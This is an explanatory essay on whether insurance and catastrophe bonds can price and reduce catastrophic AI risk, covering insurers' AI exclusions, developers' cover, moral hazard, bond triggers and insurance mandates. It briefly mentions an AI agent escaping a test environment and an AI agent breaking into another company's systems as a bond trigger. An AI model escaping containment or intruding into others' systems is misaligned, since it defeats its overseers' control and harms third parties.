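Losses also have a heavy tail when a few rare events account for much of the total, which makes past claims a poor guide to future ones. Suppose claims are $10 million a year in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other year. The average is about $110 million a year, but an insurer with twenty years of records has an 82 percent chance of never having seen the bad year. It would then estimate the expected loss at an eleventh of the true figure. Insurers aware of this problem charge more or refuse to sell coverage.

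### Which insurers exclude AI

Most insurers have not priced AI risk. Trout and colleagues find that most of insurers' exposure is "silent" cover, under older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers set the premiums for those policies without AI in mind. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that policies expressly cover some losses, exclude others and do not mention the rest.

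More insurers are moving to exclude generative AI from their policies. Many American insurers use standard wording from ISO, which is owned by the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered an optional clause for general liability policies that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. Two narrower versions remove only part of this cover. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use these clauses or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year.

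Those records don't show how many customers have lost cover. In July, a lawyer interviewed for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) thought that nobody would know until companies renewed their policies. By November, the exclusions had also reached professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

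The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but developers could bear some of the cost, because a customer without insurance may ask the developer to cover its losses. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

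An exclusion creates no market discipline because it treats careful and careless companies alike. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has asked insurers for a more nuanced approach, warning that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The law professors Abraham and Sharkey think the worry is exaggerated and expect insurers to develop policies for AI, as they did for cyberattacks, where insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States (Abraham and Sharkey 2026, *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*).

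Cyber insurance offers limited reassurance as a precedent for AI insurance. The cyber market took about twenty years to mature and never found a good way to check customers' safeguards, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS says generative AI fails three of the nine tests that insurers use to judge whether they can cover a risk, and strains five more. The worst problem, in its view, is that insurers cannot see which models a customer runs or whether the controls the customer describes exist.

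### What frontier developers have bought

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, with help from the broker Aon. Another source put the figure much lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims (Insurance Journal (2025)). Even $300 million is less than a tenth of the earlier rough estimate of what OpenAI's lawsuits might cost.

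OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims, according to the same report. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compares OpenAI's insurance with the $60 billion it had raised. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI* adds that Anthropic was already using its own money towards its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both accounts rely on the Financial Times, so they don't confirm the story independently. Part of it was later supported when Anthropic disclosed in a filing that insurance had not paid for the whole settlement, as Sellers reports.

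Anthropic also warned investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Insurers might lack both the money and the expertise to cover such harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

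A developer that sets aside its own money for claims keeps its incentive to be careful, since its shareholders bear the loss. But no outsider has inspected the company or priced the risk. Insurers do price directors and officers insurance, which protects managers against lawsuits, and Sellers reports that Anthropic's premiums are rising. The increase probably reflects the company's stock market listing more than the safety of its models, because public shareholders are much more likely to sue.

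### The lesson of cyber insurance

Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else pays for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counteract it by inspecting the company, charging less for safer conduct or refusing to cover dangerous conduct. If the insurer cannot tell the careful company from the careless one, it might charge each $1.5 billion, the average of their expected losses. A company could then skip the tests and save $1 billion without paying a higher premium.

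Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers never solved this problem. For years, most companies had to report only breaches of personal data, so insurers had little idea how often attacks happened. They judged customers with long questionnaires that missed technical details, and set most premiums by revenue or industry. A company that improved its security usually paid no less. Insurers doubled or tripled many premiums only after ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020.

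Insurers could have learned from their own claims which safeguards worked, but the lawyers they hired to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want the details written down, in case a plaintiff obtained the record. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the pattern, helping developers limit their liability without making their systems safer.

*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, in Tech Policy Press, credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second check at login) standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack evidence about which controls work best. An insurer can plausibly enforce a simple precaution that everyone agrees on, but no such precaution exists yet for preventing an AI agent from escaping a test environment.

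According to Trout and colleagues, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new dangers of electricity, and a project that pooled medical malpractice claims led to safer practices and a sharp drop in deaths. Electrical fires and medical accidents happened often enough for insurers to learn from them. Because AI lacks comparable claims data, Trout and colleagues suggest using safety test results instead.

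*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers could still reduce catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the developer's customers. A developer probably loses less business by harming outsiders than by harming customers, so there is more carelessness for an insurer to correct. The paper also thinks founders are especially likely to be overconfident about rare disasters. It expects insurance to work best under these conditions:

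- The policy covers only catastrophes, which ordinary insurance usually excludes.
- One specialised insurer covers the few largest developers. Ideally it is a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own.
- The law makes developers buy the cover and bars pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure.
- The law makes the developer pay without proof of carelessness, or makes it the only party that can be sued.

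Cristian Trout, the paper's author, doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a law. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research. In a post published by the Institute for Law & AI, an author who works for the same start-up lists Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among its competitors.

Much of this is compatible with Schwarcz and Wolff's history of cyber insurance, in which insurers relied on questionnaires instead of more accurate assessments partly because they feared losing customers to competitors. If all developers had to buy from a single insurer, it could send engineers into every one of them. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) argues that a mutual would also enforce standards and review incidents because its members' money would be at stake.

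But the members would be the companies under inspection, and they might prefer lenient inspections. A sole insurer also has no competitors to correct its prices. Even if five developers each put in $10 billion, the fund would cover only 1 percent of the $5 trillion accident considered earlier.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Bond investors have far more money than any mutual. A catastrophe bond is a bond whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens, in return for a high yield. Insurers already use them for hurricanes, earthquakes and some cyberattacks. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue them too:

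1. The developer, called the sponsor, sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to hold the money.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their money in safe assets.
3. Each year investors receive the interest on those assets plus a payment from the sponsor, called the spread.
4. If the trigger (the event defined in the contract) occurs, the vehicle pays out some or all of the money and investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

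Suppose a developer issues a $100 million bond with a 2 percent yearly chance of total loss and a 6 percent spread, while safe assets pay 4 percent. In a year without a disaster, investors earn $10 million, with $6 million from the developer and $4 million from the safe assets. Their expected loss is $2 million a year, so the remaining $4 million of the developer's payment compensates them for taking the risk.

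The extra payment compensates investors for three risks. An AI disaster would probably hit technology shares too, so the bond would lose money just when investors' other holdings were falling. The true chance of a loss might be higher than 2 percent, and the bond might be hard to resell. An investor who held 50 such bonds on unrelated disasters could expect to lose one a year and still earn 4 percent more than on safe assets, but bonds on several AI developers would be much more likely to lose money together.

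Outsiders could use the spread to estimate the probability of a disaster, but only roughly. AI Frontiers notes that catastrophe bonds have historically paid about two to five times their expected loss, so a 6 percent spread could mean a yearly chance of disaster anywhere from 1.2 to 3 percent. Comparing developers would be more informative. If two developers' bonds had the same trigger, but one paid 6 percent and the other 9 percent, investors would probably think the second developer was more dangerous.

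### What a developer would save by being safer

AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of principal and a yearly payment of 10 to 14 percent, five to seven times the expected loss, because the risk is new. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their bonds would raise $350 million to $500 million. Part of each developer's payment would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score based on audits and model evaluations, so safer developers would pay less.

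The savings would be too small to persuade the careless company to spend $1 billion on tests. In the $100 million example, suppose better safety halves the chance of disaster to 1 percent. If the spread stays at three times the expected loss, it falls to 3 percent and the developer saves $3 million a year. If investors still want 4 percentage points above the expected loss, the spread falls only to 5 percent and the developer saves $1 million a year.

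AI Frontiers estimates that the market for AI catastrophe bonds could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. If five developers split the cost of a $5 billion market equally at a 14 percent yield, each would pay $140 million a year, enough for a board to notice. Until then, the yield would matter mainly as information for regulators, customers and shareholders.

### Who writes the trigger

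A contract could use court-awarded damages as the trigger, which would be accurate but slow. Catastrophe bonds typically last three to five years, so one sold in 1984, when DuPont decided to keep using PFOA, would have ended long before the company made its largest payment 33 years later.

A parametric trigger, which depends on a measurable event, is faster. If the event were an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, investors could have lost their money within days of the attack on Hugging Face, although the harm was modest. Parametric triggers have another advantage, since a bond can pay for damage that no court would compensate, such as the lost income of shops closed by an outage. Its price could then include harm that a share price leaves out. (It still couldn't include extinction.)

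AI Frontiers also considers a trigger based on total losses across the industry, which avoids arguments about whose model caused the damage. But a careful developer's bond would then pay out after a careless rival's accident, so the bond's yield would be a weaker signal of that developer's own conduct.

A related proposal, the AI risk bond, lets each developer write its own trigger and has auditors rate the bond. If the trigger were met, the principal would go straight to victims. Supporters expect investors to demand a higher yield when a trigger is vague or narrow. They might well do so for a vague trigger, but a narrow one should lower the yield, because investors would be less likely to lose their principal. A developer could get the lowest yield by choosing a disaster that couldn't happen, so somebody other than the issuer and the investors has to write the trigger.

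The World Bank's pandemic bonds, issued in 2017, paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, because too few people had died in a second country. They paid about $196 million for the coronavirus, but only in April 2020, after it had spread around the world.

### Whether outsiders can see the risk

The AI risk bond proposal includes a model of how investors would judge the danger:

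p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

Here p is the chance that the bond pays out, μ is the impact investors expect from the AI system, τ is the level of harm that triggers payment, and s measures how unsure investors are. If μ is 4 units above τ and s is 1, p is 1.8 percent. If investors are less sure and s is 1.5, p rises to 6.5 percent. A developer that gave investors clearer information about its system would therefore pay a lower yield.

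Disclosure lowers a developer's yield only if the news is reassuring. California alleges that OpenAI had 80 incidents, of which only 27 were published. If investors had based a 2 percent chance of loss on the published incidents alone, the true chance could be almost 6 percent, and expected losses would use up the whole spread. Publishing the rest would raise the developer's yield, which gives it a reason to withhold them, so auditors would need the power to find them.

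AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors couldn't judge the danger, or thought the trigger was badly written.

### Who would have to buy cover

In the example, the developer pays $6 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $2 million. A small company might accept that to avoid bankruptcy, but Anthropic, which has just raised $79 billion, can easily absorb a $100 million loss. The largest developers therefore have little reason to issue these bonds voluntarily, and any that did might be those that privately thought the danger was higher than investors believed.

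AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance to get a licence to develop frontier models. A similar rule already requires American nuclear operators to each buy $500 million of liability insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all of them contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion.

The effect of such a rule would depend on its scope, its coverage limits and whether it allowed captives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns against a broad mandate with low limits, which would mostly cover routine claims that insurers can do little to prevent. If captives were allowed, a developer could meet the rule by buying coverage from its own subsidiary, and no outsider would set the price.

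Legislators would also have to choose how much cover to require. If they required more than insurers and bond investors were willing to sell, the rule would amount to a ban on frontier development. If they required only about $100 million per developer, which AI Frontiers suggests the market could start with, a $5 trillion accident would be almost entirely uninsured.
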